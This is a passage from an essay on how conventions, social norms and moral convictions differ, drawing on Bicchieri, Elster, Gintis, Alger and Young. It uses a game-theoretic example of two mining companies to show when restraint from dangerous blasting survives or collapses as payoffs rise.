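Southwood and Eriksson agree that conventions often develop into norms, but they think the two are different kinds of thing. They define a norm as a rule that a significant proportion of a group accept, and that the members know others accept. Accepting a rule is more than following it or wanting to follow it. In an example from the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, chess players share the habit of moving the queen in the same way, but they also criticise people who move it differently and admit that others may criticise them for doing so.

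A convention can exist without any such attitude. Some friends meet for lunch every Friday at Imelda's Inn. Another inn would have done just as well, and each goes because the others do. They all had moralistic parents, and they would stop enjoying the lunches if anyone felt obliged to come. Their arrangement meets the conditions for a convention, but it would collapse if they accepted a rule requiring them to attend. The arrangement is also a counterexample to Lewis's argument, because nobody would think worse of a friend who stayed away.

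Unlike a convention, a norm can exist even when people generally break it. Southwood and Eriksson imagine that people in Moldova generally accept that one must not urinate in public swimming pools, and know that others accept it too, but a great many of them secretly do it anyway. They feel guilty about it and would be shocked to learn how common it is.

Norms need not depend on people's desires either. Australians might all secretly want everyone to go naked on the beach, and each might prefer to undress whether or not the others did. They could still accept a rule against it and disapprove of anyone who broke it. By contrast, a convention of staying clothed could not last if people had these preferences.

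Southwood and Eriksson explain these differences by the functions of norms and conventions. Conventions help people coordinate, while norms make people accountable by giving them a recognised right to demand things of one another, even where coordination is impossible or unnecessary. Accountability may also make a convention more stable. Southwood and Eriksson think people's concern with what others are entitled to expect of them tends to last longer than self-interested desires, which come and go. If so, a convention of restraint would be safer once the companies had begun to hold each other to it.

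Some norms seem to depend on behaviour. Many people think they must pay their taxes only as long as others generally pay theirs. Southwood and Eriksson reply that this condition is part of the rule itself, which requires people to pay if others do. If nobody pays, nobody is breaking the rule, and everyone may still accept it. The norm on the hill has the same form. If both companies blast, their managers may still sincerely accept that a company must hold back when its rival does, but their accepting it does not protect the miners.

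This account differs from Bicchieri's in the swimming pool case. She could agree that a norm exists if the swimmers would prefer to comply whenever they thought someone might catch them. They would then be conditional followers whose condition is not met under water. But Southwood and Eriksson allow that the swimmers might prefer to break the rule even after considering their wish to avoid disapproval. In that case they have no conditional preference for complying, so there is no social norm on Bicchieri's definition. Her definition seems more useful for explaining restraint because it ties the norm to what people would do, while Southwood and Eriksson's better explains why people keep condemning a breach that has become common.

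Their account may also make social norms too moral. Bicchieri describes women who dislike wearing a veil and don't believe that anyone ought to wear one. Each sees the others veiled, assumes that they are religiously committed to it, and concludes that they expect the same of her. So they all wear the veil, each thinking that she is the only one who feels as she does. If nearly everyone is in this position, too few people accept the rule for it to count as a norm on Southwood and Eriksson's definition. Yet a woman who wears the veil because she fears what her neighbours would think is under the same pressure whether or not she is right about them, which is a problem for the possible reply that the women only believe there is a norm.

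### The appearance of morality

On Bicchieri's account, a social norm depends on expectations, as a convention does, though from outside it can look like a moral norm. People who break it may feel guilty, those who suffer from the breach may feel wronged, and some people follow it even when nobody is watching. Bicchieri imagines a man who has heard so many lies that he no longer expects the truth from anybody. If he learns that people expect him to be truthful, he will probably think they have no right to, and will feel no guilt about lying to them. The same is true of the companies in the table, where the penalty of 4*k* applies only when one of them has held back, and not when both go ahead.

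Following a norm also differs from caring about the other person. Bicchieri suggests a test in which the second player has to do the opposite of whatever the first does, so the first must choose between exploiting the other and being exploited. A benevolent person will choose to be exploited if she does not lose too much by it, but someone who cooperates only because it is the norm has no reason to. With the payoffs above, a company in this position does better by 5 if it goes ahead, whatever its *k*.

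Hume's farmer, who leaves his neighbour's goods alone as long as the neighbour does the same, may come to feel that stealing is wrong and be ashamed to think of it. Bicchieri would still call his rule a social norm if he felt free to steal once his neighbours had started.

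## Internalized moral norms and personal conviction

Chloe, the flatmate who thinks it wrong to leave dirt for somebody else to clean, seems to follow a moral norm. We could test this by moving her to a larger flat where the residents never wipe the sink, see nothing wrong with that, and couldn't tell who had cleaned it because so many people use the bathroom. If she still wipes the sink, her expectations of the others can't explain it.

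The test is whether Chloe would keep the rule when nobody can see her and the people around her break it. She then has no empirical expectation, because others don't follow the rule, and no normative one, because they don't care whether she does. She might still fear a fine from the landlord, and such a penalty can make people comply whatever their neighbours do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a ban on naked sunbathing, which people may obey only to avoid being punished. But if nobody can see what Chloe does, fear of a fine can't explain her behaviour either.

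Passing the test doesn't show that a conviction is strong. Chloe's preference is unconditional, because it doesn't depend on what others do or think, but she might still give up if the sink took an hour to clean.

Asking people about their convictions is a poor substitute for testing their behavior. The encyclopedia cites a 1960 study by Freeman and Ataöv as evidence that people's beliefs about honesty, usually acquired in childhood, often don't correlate with how honestly they behave.

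### Bicchieri and Elster on moral norms

Bicchieri distinguishes moral norms from social norms by whether people's preference for complying is conditional on their expectations about others. A moral norm requires a commitment that, at least in principle, does not depend on those expectations. Since the difference lies in a person's attitude to the rule, the same rule about the sink can be a moral norm for Chloe and a social norm for Ben.

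In *Fehr on Altruism, Emotion, and Norms*, the social theorist Jon Elster (2005) argues that work on cooperation by the economist Ernst Fehr and his collaborators points to a further category, quasi-moral norms, which are neither moral nor social. A quasi-moral norm takes effect when a person can see what others are doing, whereas a social norm takes effect when others can see what she is doing.

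Suppose some gardeners share a well in a dry summer. A gauge shows the total water drawn, but nobody can tell how much each gardener took. A gardener who uses less because the gauge shows that the others are using less is following a quasi-moral norm. If she would use less whatever the gauge showed, she is following a moral norm.

Bicchieri's definitions don't clearly cover the gardener who watches the gauge. The gardener's preference depends only on an empirical expectation, as it would with a convention, but she isn't solving a coordination problem, because she would have better tomatoes if she cheated. On the hill at T = 5, a company with a quasi-moral norm would hold back until its rival blasted, even after learning that nobody thought blasting was wrong any more, while a company following a social norm would stop holding back once it learned this.

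Some moral norms also require a person to look at what others are doing. Elster (1989) notes in *Social Norms and Economic Theory* that moral norms derived from utilitarian ethics are concerned with consequences. Suppose a director cares equally about both companies' payoffs and her rival is already blasting. At T = 5, she holds back, because the two companies then get 5 between them, compared with 4 if she joins in. At T = 3, she blasts, because they would get only 3 if she held back and still get 4 if she joins in. She is equally convinced of her principle in both cases but acts differently. The test therefore works best for rules that forbid a particular act, such as blasting above the old wall.

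### What "internalized" can mean

People often describe a conviction like Chloe's as an internalized norm. *The interplay of social identity and norm psychology* quotes the sociologist John Finley Scott, who called this a metaphor because it implies that something has moved from outside the mind to inside it. "Internalized" can refer to where a rule came from, what enforces it, or whether a person's compliance depends on other people.

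A rule's origin, its enforcement, and whether compliance depends on other people can vary independently. Chloe's compliance doesn't depend on others, whether she learned her rule from her parents or worked it out for herself at thirty. Ben learned his rule from his flatmates and may feel guilty when he breaks it, so its origin and enforcement both fit the metaphor of internalization. But if he feels guilty only as long as the others keep wiping the sink, his compliance still depends on them.

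Schram and Charness (2012), in *Social and moral norms in the laboratory*, distinguish social from moral norms by how they are enforced, associating social norms with observation by others and external sanctions, and moral norms with introspection and internal sanctions. This fits a person who behaves well in private, but it doesn't settle whether she will keep complying after others stop. *How we learn social norms* describes people who have internalized a norm as following it even when those around them do not. The article suggests that a person might store such a norm among her values, as a picture of what the majority does, or as a default for uncertain situations. A norm stored in the second way seems likely to change if the majority's behavior changes.

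Some formal models define "internalization" in a way that makes restraint depend on what other people do. *Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman, 2021) defines it as a tendency to follow the majority of one's community even at the expense of one's own fitness, meaning one's success in surviving and reproducing. An internalizer in this sense cooperates even when unseen if most of her group cooperates, but she may internalize a norm of not cooperating if most of the group doesn't.

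Such people can still have a large effect on others. In computer simulations, Odouard and colleagues had agents decide whether to accept a loss to produce a larger benefit for their group. The group withheld benefits from those it caught defecting, but about half of all actions went unobserved. Internalizers never made up more than about a third of the population on average. They raised cooperation mainly by changing what the other agents did, and raised it most when they were only about a tenth of the population. They helped start bouts of cooperation when cooperation was very rare, and made those bouts last longer. However, they also tended to push groups towards extremes, including extreme defection.

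The sociologist Talcott Parsons argued that children learn their society's norms from parents and others close to them, come to feel a need to follow them, and then comply without external sanctions. If this were true of norms in general, they would change slowly, people's behaviour would follow their beliefs about what is right, and people who had internalized a norm would follow it even if they expected others to break it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the evidence doesn't support this. Norms can change abruptly, and strangers can form new ones quickly. The entry concludes that Parsons may have explained one conception of moral norms, but not social norms in general.

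### How a capacity for conviction could evolve

A person who follows a rule from conviction sometimes accepts a loss that a more calculating person would avoid. It may therefore seem strange that humans evolved the ability to form convictions, since people who obey rules only when it benefits them might be expected to do better.

Gintis (2003), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Altruism*, argues that people pursue goals evolution has given them rather than fitness itself. These goals track fitness well in a stable environment but badly when culture is changing the environment quickly. Someone who learns to value cleanliness or planning ahead for its own sake may then do better than someone who sees no point in either. A person who can't internalize norms could imitate someone who can, but doesn't want to.

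In Gintis's model, a gene that lets its carriers internalize norms lowers their fitness by a fraction *u*, while a useful norm raises fitness by a fraction *t*. His simulations set *u* at 0.05 and *t* at 0.3, so a carrier who has learned the norm has a fitness of 0.95 × 1.3, or about 1.24, compared with 1 for someone without the gene. Once everybody has the gene and the norm, this advantage keeps both in place.

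The gene spreads less easily while it is rare, because a carrier's partner then usually lacks it. Half of their children inherit the gene, and only half of those pick up the norm from their parents. If partners pair at random, carriers who have the norm would therefore need a fitness above 2 for the gene to spread. Gintis suggests several ways around this. Carriers may tend to pair with one another, parents may pass on the useful norm more readily than its absence, or the gene may have other benefits.

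Once people can internalize useful norms, they can also internalize norms that reduce their fitness. Gintis calls this hitchhiking, an idea he takes from Herbert Simon. People learn rules about hygiene and honesty in much the same way, and can examine only a few of them critically. In the basic model, an altruistic norm that reduces its followers' fitness by a share *s* is stable if *s* is smaller than *γ*, where *γ* measures how effectively schools, rituals and social pressure teach the norm to people who did not learn it from their parents.

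People also copy those who are doing better than they are. If *α* is the strength of this tendency, the altruistic norm survives only if

*α* < (*γ* − *s*)/(1 − *γ*).

When *γ* is 0.3 and *s* is 0.05, the norm can withstand copying up to a strength of about 0.36. If *s* rises to 0.2, the limit falls to about 0.14. Gintis expects copying to be too weak to destroy altruistic norms unless following them requires a very large sacrifice. But he thinks a norm of contributing according to one's ability and taking according to one's needs would fail, because those who broke it would gain too much. So on his account a whole society can lose a conviction when living by it comes to require a large sacrifice, even if everyone once held it sincerely.

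The model does not by itself explain why the norms people internalize tend to help their groups. To address this, Gintis simulated 256 groups of 100 people and gave each group its own norm, which could help or harm it. At the start about a tenth of the people followed their group's norm, and by the end more than 85 per cent did. No group with a harmful norm survived. The simulations show that this process could work, but not that human evolution took this course.

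Sergey Gavrilets and Peter Richerson, in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization* (2017), modeled individuals who chose whether to join in collective action and whether to punish those who didn't. At first the individuals gave norms no weight. The ability to internalize norms evolved under a wide range of conditions, but much more easily when groups promoted punishing free riders than when they promoted only participation. Most individuals ended up with an intermediate level of internalization. A few would make extreme sacrifices no matter how much they lost, and a few were completely immune to norms.

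Conviction might evolve even among people who compete. In *Cooperation, social norm internalization, and hierarchical societies*, individuals produce something together and then fight over shares of it. Cooperation still emerges, though the societies also become hierarchical.

Conviction may also attract partners. *A lineage explanation of human normative guidance* suggests that where food sharing is essential, even a calculating person has reason to prefer partners who find sharing rewarding in itself. Others cannot see this motive, so a person may need to make a sacrifice to show that she has it. On the hill at T = 3, a company known for its directors' convictions would remove its rival's only reason for blasting, the fear that the company will blast first. But at T = 5, a rival that cared only about its own payoffs would take advantage of such a company.

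### Three ways of representing conviction

The payoffs in the table leave out conviction. The simplest way to include it is to subtract a moral penalty, *m*, whenever a company goes ahead. A company that goes ahead alone then gets T − *m*, and if both go ahead, each gets 2 − *m*.

In *Modelling social norms*, Gavrilets, Tverskoi and Sánchez (2024) trace this approach to the economist George Akerlof. In his model, someone who breaks a rule she believes in suffers a fixed loss and also loses reputation in proportion to the number of other people who believe in the rule. Only the fixed loss corresponds to *m*. Unlike Bicchieri's penalty of *k*L, *m* is the same whatever the rival does.

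Since *m* is finite, a large enough payoff will outweigh it. *m* may also change over time. Gavrilets and colleagues describe a model by Matthew Rabin in which a person who does something she thinks is wrong can ease her discomfort either by doing less of it or by persuading herself that it is acceptable. Making people more averse to immorality can therefore lead them to act immorally more often, particularly if they help one another find excuses.

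In other models, people's views move towards their own conduct, so a conviction that doesn't depend on others' behaviour may still depend on the person's own. Suppose a manager thinks that her company should never blast above the wall, but the company blasts there ten times a year and she signs the orders. If the number of blasts she finds acceptable moves one fifth of the way towards ten each year, it will be two after one year, 3.6 after two and nearly five after three.

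The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull represent conviction differently, in *Homo Moralis* (2013). Their formula gives some weight to what would happen if everyone acted as the person does, a thought they associate with Kant. If *x* is a company's own choice and *y* is its rival's, its utility is

U = (1 − *κ*) π(*x*, *y*) + *κ* π(*x*, *x*).

Here π(*x*, *y*) is the payoff the company gets, and π(*x*, *x*) is what it would get if its rival made the same choice. The weight *κ* (kappa, unrelated to Bicchieri's *k*) lies between 0 and 1. A company with a *κ* of 0 cares only about its actual payoff. A company with a *κ* of 1 compares the 4 it would get if both held back with the 2 it would get if both went ahead, and holds back whatever its rival does. At values in between, the company's choice may depend on its rival's choice.

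The formula has an evolutionary explanation. Suppose a new type of company meets others of its own type with probability *κ*, and otherwise meets companies that choose *y*. If every company of the new type chooses *x*, each earns an average payoff of (1 − *κ*) π(*x*, *y*) + *κ* π(*x*, *x*), which is the same as the formula. Companies that try to maximise this utility therefore do as well as they can given whom they meet, even if they have never thought about it.

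A Kantian weight isn't tied to any particular act. If engineers built a retaining wall that made it better for both companies to blast than for both to hold back, a company with a *κ* of 1 would start blasting. A director with a moral cost attached to blasting would still feel that it was wrong, unless she changed her mind about what made it wrong.

People with Kantian concern can also care about how much others are doing. *Norms and norm change* (Alger, 2025) combines Kantian concern with material self-interest and attitudes towards sacrificing more or less than others. In Alger's model, these preferences determine both a person's moral norm and how many others must cooperate before that person does. Someone may therefore have a view about what is right and still wait for others before acting on it.

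Conviction can also be an absolute constraint. Psychologists call a value protected or sacred when people refuse to trade it for any amount of money or other benefit. On this view, the company removes going ahead from its list of options rather than assigning it a low payoff. It then chooses the best remaining option, which on the hill is to hold back. Some scholars think the use of nuclear weapons has become taboo in this sense, so that leaders hardly consider it.

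Representing an absolute constraint by treating any violation as infinitely bad creates a difficulty when outcomes are uncertain. If causing a landslide were infinitely bad, then so would be any act with the slightest chance of causing one, including driving a lorry up the hill. The director could instead forbid a kind of act, such as blasting above the wall, or any act whose risk exceeds a certain level. But if she sets that level by considering what the mine needs, she is still trading safety against those needs.

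### Is there a sharp line between moral and conventional rules?

The psychologist Elliot Turiel argued that even young children can tell moral rules from conventional ones. They tend to think that hitting another child would be wrong even if the teacher allowed it, but that wearing pyjamas to school would be fine if the school allowed it. In Turiel's view, moral rules concern harm, justice and rights, and apply regardless of what authorities or local customs permit.

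Daniel Kelly, Stephen Stich and colleagues challenged this view in *Harm, Affect, and the Moral/Conventional Distinction* (2007). They asked adults about kinds of harmful acts that earlier studies had mostly ignored. In one example, an officer whips a sailor who got drunk when he should have been on watch. People were much more likely to accept the whipping if it happened three hundred years ago, when it was a common punishment, than on a modern ship. Their judgements of a harmful act thus seemed to depend on custom and the law, and Turiel took such dependence to be a sign of convention.

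Turiel's defenders can reply that past and present settings differ in more than their customs. A sailor three hundred years ago knew that he might be whipped for drunkenness, and the punishment would not have humiliated him as it would a sailor now. A person might apply the same principle against cruelty to both cases and reach different verdicts. But this reply may also make conventions look more like moral rules. Perhaps it is wrong to wear pyjamas to a funeral because the mourners expect other clothes and would be hurt, whereas nobody would be hurt in a place where everybody wore them. If customs matter because they affect what people expect and what hurts them, conventional rules may rest on the same principles as moral ones.

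*Are moral norms distinct from social norms?* argues that both Bicchieri's and Elster's classifications should be abandoned because they fail to capture the causally important features of norms, though it accepts that both writers draw attention to important and neglected facts about why people comply. This criticism seems too strong for restraint between rivals. If two directors differ only in whether their restraint depends on the rival's conduct, they will act differently when the rival starts to blast. That difference has a causal effect, whether or not rules fall neatly into moral and conventional kinds.

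People may also follow the same rule for a mixture of reasons. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of *Norms in the Wild* suggests that handwashing may rest partly on unconditional preferences and partly on conditional ones. People who see handwashing as a contribution to the whole community's health, for example, may have a preference for it that depends partly on whether others do it too. It is therefore better to apply the test to a particular person following a particular rule than to handwashing in general.

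### Conditional rules and conflicting duties

A person can also sincerely hold a conditional moral rule, such as that one must pay taxes if others do. Suppose a director believes that blasting is wrong only while the rival company holds back. She would follow this rule even if no one were watching, and she believes in it regardless of what others think, but it won't restrain her once the rival blasts. Elster would call her norm quasi-moral, though one could equally call it a moral norm of fairness. For predicting restraint, the name matters less than the condition, which makes her conduct resemble that of someone following a social norm.

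Some convictions depend on conditions other than whether others comply. Another director may think that blasting is wrong because it endangers miners. If the rival's blasting has already driven everyone off the hill, she may decide that further blasting would endanger nobody, and blast. She still holds her conviction and would stop if the miners came back. The director with the rule about fairness would blast even with miners on the hill, as long as the rival was blasting too.

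A conviction can also be unconditional and still give way to another duty. If a flatmate cuts her hand and needs to go to hospital, Chloe will leave the sink dirty, and nobody would conclude that she didn't care about keeping it clean. The philosopher W. D. Ross held that we have many such duties, each binding unless a weightier one conflicts with it. An absolute constraint can't be outweighed in this way. A director who accepted absolute rules against both blasting and abandoning trapped miners would have no permissible option if only a blast could reach them.

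Conflicts of duty are especially important when an act becomes more profitable. A director who would never blast for her own gain may believe that she owes her workers secure jobs. If the rival blasts and undercuts her prices, she may conclude that restraint will cost the workers their livelihoods. The gains she would refuse for herself then become a moral reason to blast. She may be right, but she may also be rationalising, as the people in Rabin's model do, and even she may find it hard to tell which.

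Someone with a fixed moral cost may also appear to follow a conditional rule. At T = 5, a company loses 1 by holding back if its rival holds back, and 2 if its rival blasts. A director whose moral cost *m* is between 1 and 2 will therefore hold back if her rival does and blast if her rival blasts, although she thinks blasting is equally wrong in both cases.

### When an organisation internalizes a norm

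Companies and states don't feel guilt, although the people who run them may. An organisation can still adopt a rule from outside, enforce it on itself and keep following it when others don't. Like Ben, it may do only some of these things. A board could forbid all blasting, appoint inspectors and dismiss anyone who disobeyed, but add that the rule would lapse if a competitor started blasting. The company would then enforce the rule on itself, but its restraint would depend on what its competitor did.

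In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change* (1998), Martha Finnemore and Kathryn Sikkink describe how norms spread among states. At first, committed campaigners try to persuade governments to adopt a norm. Once enough states have adopted it, others follow, often because they want legitimacy and the good opinion of other states. Finnemore and Sikkink call a norm internalized when people take it for granted and hardly debate it any more. For instance, few people now argue over whether women should be allowed to vote.

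Taking a rule for granted is different from following it out of conviction. An official who has never considered breaking a rule may also never have considered whether she would keep it if other states broke it. If a rival state breaks it openly, she will have to consider this, and she may find that she thinks the act it forbids is wrong, or that she can't remember the rule's purpose.

Law can make restraint depend less on what officials believe. Elster points out that the specialists who enforce legal norms have a selfish reason to do so, since they will lose their jobs if they don't. A government inspector may therefore stop a company from blasting even if he and the directors think the ban is silly. But the ban restrains the company only as long as the legislature keeps it and the government is willing to enforce it. A government that forbids its own agencies to do something can often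 change that rule too.

Procedures can also hold an organisation back. If a mining company has sold its dynamite and let its blasting licence lapse, the directors can't start blasting the morning after the price of ore rises. They first have to buy more dynamite and obtain a new licence, and somebody may object in the meantime. These obstacles make going ahead slower and more expensive, whatever the directors' convictions.

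Staff may have convictions of their own. Finnemore and Sikkink emphasise the role of professions, whose training teaches values along with technical skills. If mining engineers learn as students that blasting above a certain line is malpractice, a director who orders it may find nobody willing to draw up the plans. However, the engineers who refuse may also be the most likely to leave, and the company can replace them with people who have no such scruples.

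How far a board's decisions reflect its members' convictions depends on its voting rule. Suppose that five directors have moral costs of 0, ½, 2, 3 and 3, and that each votes to blast if the gain from blasting exceeds her own moral cost. Under majority rule, the company blasts when the gain exceeds 2. If a director with a moral cost of 3 retires and her successor has a moral cost of 0, the company will blast when the gain exceeds ½, even though the other four directors' convictions have not changed. If blasting required a unanimous vote, the gain would have to exceed 3 both before and after the retirement, because one director with a moral cost of 3 remains. A new owner could remove this protection by replacing that director or changing the voting rule.

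## What happens to each kind of norm when payoffs shift

Suppose the price of ore rises gradually over several years, while the other payoffs on the hill stay at 4, 2 and 0. T goes from 3 to 3.5, then to 3.9, and eventually past 4. Both companies hold back at first, and how long each continues depends on why it holds back.

### A convention in a single round

At T = 3, a company with no moral feelings about blasting had to be more than two thirds sure that its rival would hold back. At other ore prices, the threshold was 2/(6 − T).

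| T | 2 | 3 | 3.5 | 3.9 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence needed | 50% | 67% | 80% | 95% | 100% |

Suppose each company is 85 per cent sure that the other will hold back. At T = 3.6 they need to be 83 per cent sure, so both still hold back. At T = 3.7 they need to be 87 per cent sure, so both blast. Someone watching the hill would have seen no change while T rose from 3 to 3.6, and then a complete collapse of restraint when it rose by another 0.1. They could have inferred from the years of restraint that each company's confidence was above the threshold, but not by how much.

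The collapse may come even sooner, because each company knows that its rival's temptation has grown too. If knowing this lowers a company's confidence in its rival from 85 to 80 per cent, the company will blast as soon as T passes 3.5.

Restraint may not return when ore becomes cheap again. T matters to a company only if its rival might hold back, so two companies that have learned to expect blasting from each other will keep blasting at T = 3, or even at T = 1. Acemoglu and Jackson (2015), in *History, Expectations, and Leadership in the Evolution of Social Norms*, find a similar effect in a model of successive generations. If people look back far enough, history alone determines whether they have a norm of high or low cooperation.

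### Rivals who meet again

When T is above 4, two companies that play Trigger can keep up a convention of restraint if *w*, the weight they give to the next round, is at least (T − 4)/(T − 2). The weight needed rises from one third at T = 5 to two thirds at T = 8, and approaches 1 as T grows. A company with a weight of 0.9 would hold back until T passed 22.

That figure assumes that the rival notices a breach before the next round. If a breach stays hidden for *n* rounds, the condition becomes

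*w*ⁿ ≥ (T − 4)/(T − 2).

For companies with a weight of 0.9, a delay makes a great difference:

| Rounds before the rival notices | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest T at which restraint holds | 22 | 12.5 | 9.4 | 6.9 | 5.1 |

A new drill that made blasting easier to hide could therefore end restraint even if the price of ore stayed the same. Companies that expect the price to rise could prepare by inspecting each other's mines more often.

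These limits also assume that each company is certain its rival plays Trigger. If there is a 60 per cent chance of another round and a company thinks its rival might always go ahead instead, it needs to see at least a 2/(9 − T) probability that the rival plays Trigger in order to hold back. That probability is one half at T = 5, two thirds at T = 6 and four fifths at T = 6.5, and at T = 7 the company would have to be certain. A higher chance of another round moves the collapse to a higher T, but the collapse is just as sudden.

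A short boom can do as much damage as a lasting one. A company that breaks the pattern gets 2 in every later round whatever the price of ore, so if breaches are detected immediately, only the value of T in the year of the breach matters. One unexpected year at T = 25 would end restraint between companies with a weight of 0.9.

If the companies can see the boom coming, restraint may end before it arrives. Suppose T is 5 now and both companies know it will be 25 in the tenth year. They expect to blast from then on, so restraint unravels back to the present, just as it does when their leases have a known end. They could avoid this by agreeing that the boom year doesn't count and that restraint resumes afterwards. If T were 3 now, they could hold back until the boom without such an agreement, because holding back would be the best reply to a rival that does the same.

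### A social norm under the same pressure

A social norm adds a penalty for exploiting a rival that holds back. Bicchieri's penalty is *k* times the victim's loss, which is 4 here. In a single round, a company that is sure its rival will hold back does the same until T passes 4 + 4*k*, which is 6 if *k* is one half. At that value of *k*, the confidence a company needs in its rival's restraint is 4/(10 − T), which rises from 80 per cent at T = 5 to 89 per cent at T = 5.5. So a social norm can survive in the temptation form, but it breaks down as suddenly as a convention does.

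It can also give way at an unchanged T if the companies learn that nobody objects to blasting any more, or if blasting does less harm, which shrinks the penalty. Suppose a new drainage system cuts the victim's loss from 4 to 1. A company with a *k* of one half then suffers a penalty of only ½ for going ahead alone, so at T = 5 it prefers 4.5 to 4.

### Conviction has a price too

A company gains T − 4 by blasting if its rival holds back, and 2 if its rival blasts. At T = 5, a director with a moral cost *m* of 1.5 therefore holds back only if her rival does. A director with an *m* of 2.5 holds back in either case, and continues to do so until T passes 6.5.

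Even a small moral cost makes a convention much sturdier. At T = 3, a company with no moral cost needs to be two thirds confident that its rival will hold back before it does the same. That threshold falls to one third if *m* is 1, and to one sixth if *m* is 1.5. At T = 5, a company with no moral cost would never hold back in a single round, but one with an *m* of 1.5 needs only to think its rival is as likely as not to hold back.

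Once T passes 6.5, the director with an *m* of 2.5 exploits a restrained rival but holds back against an aggressive one. At T = 7, she gains 3 by blasting if her rival holds back, which is more than her moral cost, but only 2 if her rival blasts. Game theorists call a game with this structure chicken, or the snowdrift game. Helbing and Johansson (2010), in *Cooperation, Norms, and Revolutions*, classify games with two options by two differences. The first is what a company gains by holding back when its rival blasts, here *m* − 2. The second is what it gains by holding back when its rival does too, here 4 + *m* − T.

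| | T below 4 + *m* | T above 4 + *m* |
|---|---|---|
| ***m* below 2** | Assurance form | Temptation form |
| ***m* above 2** | Holds back whatever the rival does | Chicken |

A rising T moves a company from the left column to the right. In a large population of companies, restraint then collapses if convictions are weak and declines if they are strong. Helbing and Johansson's formula for the stable mixture in chicken implies that if every company has an *m* of 2.5, half hold back at T = 7 and a quarter at T = 8.

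Against a restrained rival, a company with Kantian concern holds back if its Kantian weight *κ* is at least (T − 4)/(T − 2), which is one third at T = 5 and two thirds at T = 8. Trigger requires the same minimum weight on the next round. A patient company holds back because blasting now would lead its rival to blast later, while a Kantian company imagines its rival blasting at the same time. In both cases, the prospect of both companies blasting offsets the attraction of T. The Kantian company's restraint doesn't depend on its rival noticing a breach, so it finds a hidden breach no more attractive than an open one.

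If the rival is already blasting, a Kantian company holds back as long as its weight is at least one half, whatever T is. A company with a weight of 0.6 therefore holds back against an aggressive rival at any ore price, but starts to exploit a restrained one when T rises above 7. A company with a weight of exactly 1 ignores T but still responds to the other payoffs, and only an absolute constraint holds under every change in the payoffs.

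So a convention can sometimes hold at a higher T than moral conviction does. A director with an *m* of 2.5 gives way at T = 6.5, whereas patient companies that detect every breach immediately can sustain a convention until T = 22. But the director's restraint doesn't depend on future dealings or on a rival noticing a breach.

### Conviction on one side only

Suppose the directors of the northern company have an *m* of 2.5, those of the southern company have no moral feelings about blasting, and T is 5. The northern company holds back and gets 0, while the southern company blasts and gets 5. If the northern company had also blasted, each would have got 2. The northern directors' conviction has kept them from doing what they think is wrong, and may have made the hill a little safer, but it hasn't secured mutual restraint.

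Further rounds don't help if the northern company holds back every year, because its rival gets 5 a year by blasting and would get only 4 by stopping. A less scrupulous company that answered blasting with blasting would give the same rival a reason to hold back. In the temptation form, a rival may therefore behave worse towards someone it knows has firm convictions than towards someone who retaliates.

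The northern company could retaliate without blasting. If it owns the only road off the hill, it can close the road to a rival that blasts. At T = 5, this is enough to deter the rival if the road is worth more than 1 a year to it. At T = 8, the road would have to be worth more than 4. A company can therefore refrain from blasting unconditionally and still make its other dealings depend on what its rival does.

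### Why a convention can outlast its reasons

When payoffs other than T change, a convention may survive even though everybody would be better off without it. Suppose a railway offers to build a line to the hilltop, but only if both companies mine there. Each company would now get 6 if both go ahead, compared with 4 if both hold back. T is still 3, so a company that expects its rival to hold back would lose 1 by going ahead alone, and both continue to hold back.

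Young (2015), in *The Evolution of Social Norms*, observes that norms respond "very sluggishly" to changes in their costs and benefits. When they do change, they tend to change suddenly, because each person who switches gives others a reason to follow. For example, a change in American law in the early 1960s made the expected benefits about the same for retiring at any age from 62 to 65, yet retirements still peaked at 65 until well into the 1990s. Young suggests that 65 had become the "normal" age in people's minds and remained a rule of thumb long after it had lost its economic importance.

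A norm can also survive a change in payoffs if people change its terms. As pistols replaced swords in the eighteenth century, duels became more deadly. Duellists in England and the United States kept their pistols, but the French went back to rapiers and adopted rules that limited the risk of serious injury while still letting a gentleman defend his honour. Repeated attempts to ban duelling had less effect. Young cites a count of nine failed attempts in nineteenth-century France.

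Foot-binding shows how people can abandon a norm that nobody wants to abandon alone. The Manchu government started trying to abolish the practice in 1665 (Ye and Zino, 2024, *Data-informed modeling of the formation, persistence, and evolution of social norms*), but most women in northern rural counties still had bound feet at the start of the twentieth century. Women there began to abandon it in the 1910s, and the norm was gone within about thirty years. Young follows the political scientist Gerry Mackie in giving much of the credit to reformers who organised families into societies whose members pledged not to bind their daughters' feet or let their sons marry women with bound feet. A family that joined could expect to find husbands for its daughters among the other members. The two mining companies could do something similar by signing the railway contract together.

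These cases show that norms can persist after payoffs change, but they are a poor guide to restraint at a high T. A family that gave up foot-binding alone harmed its daughter's prospects, and a company that ignores the railway's offer loses nothing by staying put as long as its rival also stays put. At T = 5, a company gains by moving alone, so it has no reason to wait for the other unless something beyond the payoffs of a single round holds it back.

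### What occasional mistakes do

A convention that nobody wants to leave can still collapse by accident. In the models Young describes, people usually choose the best reply to what they have seen others do, but sometimes they do something else because they are inattentive or experimenting. If these deviations keep happening, the population will eventually move from one convention to another and back. When deviations are very rare, the population spends nearly all its time in one state, called the stochastically stable state.

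In simple games with two self-enforcing outcomes, the stochastically stable outcome is usually the risk-dominant one, meaning the one people would choose if they thought the others equally likely to do either thing. *Evolutionary games on graphs* describes a stag hunt in which hunting the stag is the better choice only if more than two thirds of the players do it, as with restraint on the hill at T = 3. It reports that only the risk-dominant outcome is stochastically stable in games of this kind. At T = 3 that outcome is mutual blasting. Restraint would be risk-dominant only if T were below 2.

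This prediction is about the very long run, and how long it takes to come true depends on T. Suppose thirty companies meet in random pairs. Each year, a company responds to what the other twenty-nine did the year before, except that one year in twenty it blasts by accident. At T = 3, a company keeps holding back as long as fewer than ten of the others blasted the year before.

| T | Accidental blasts needed to start a collapse | How often a company would see that many in one year |
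|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10 | Less than once in a million years |
| 3.5 | 6 | About once in 370 years |
| 3.9 | 2 | About two years in five |

The theory predicts that restraint will eventually collapse. The companies can ignore this at T = 3, because their mines will be empty long before it happens, but not at T = 3.9. Each company still prefers to hold back if the others do, so the rise in T hasn't changed what they intend to do, but it has removed nearly all the room for error. Restraint is much harder to restore than to lose. Once everyone blasts, at least twenty companies would have to hold back by accident in the same year to restore it at T = 3.

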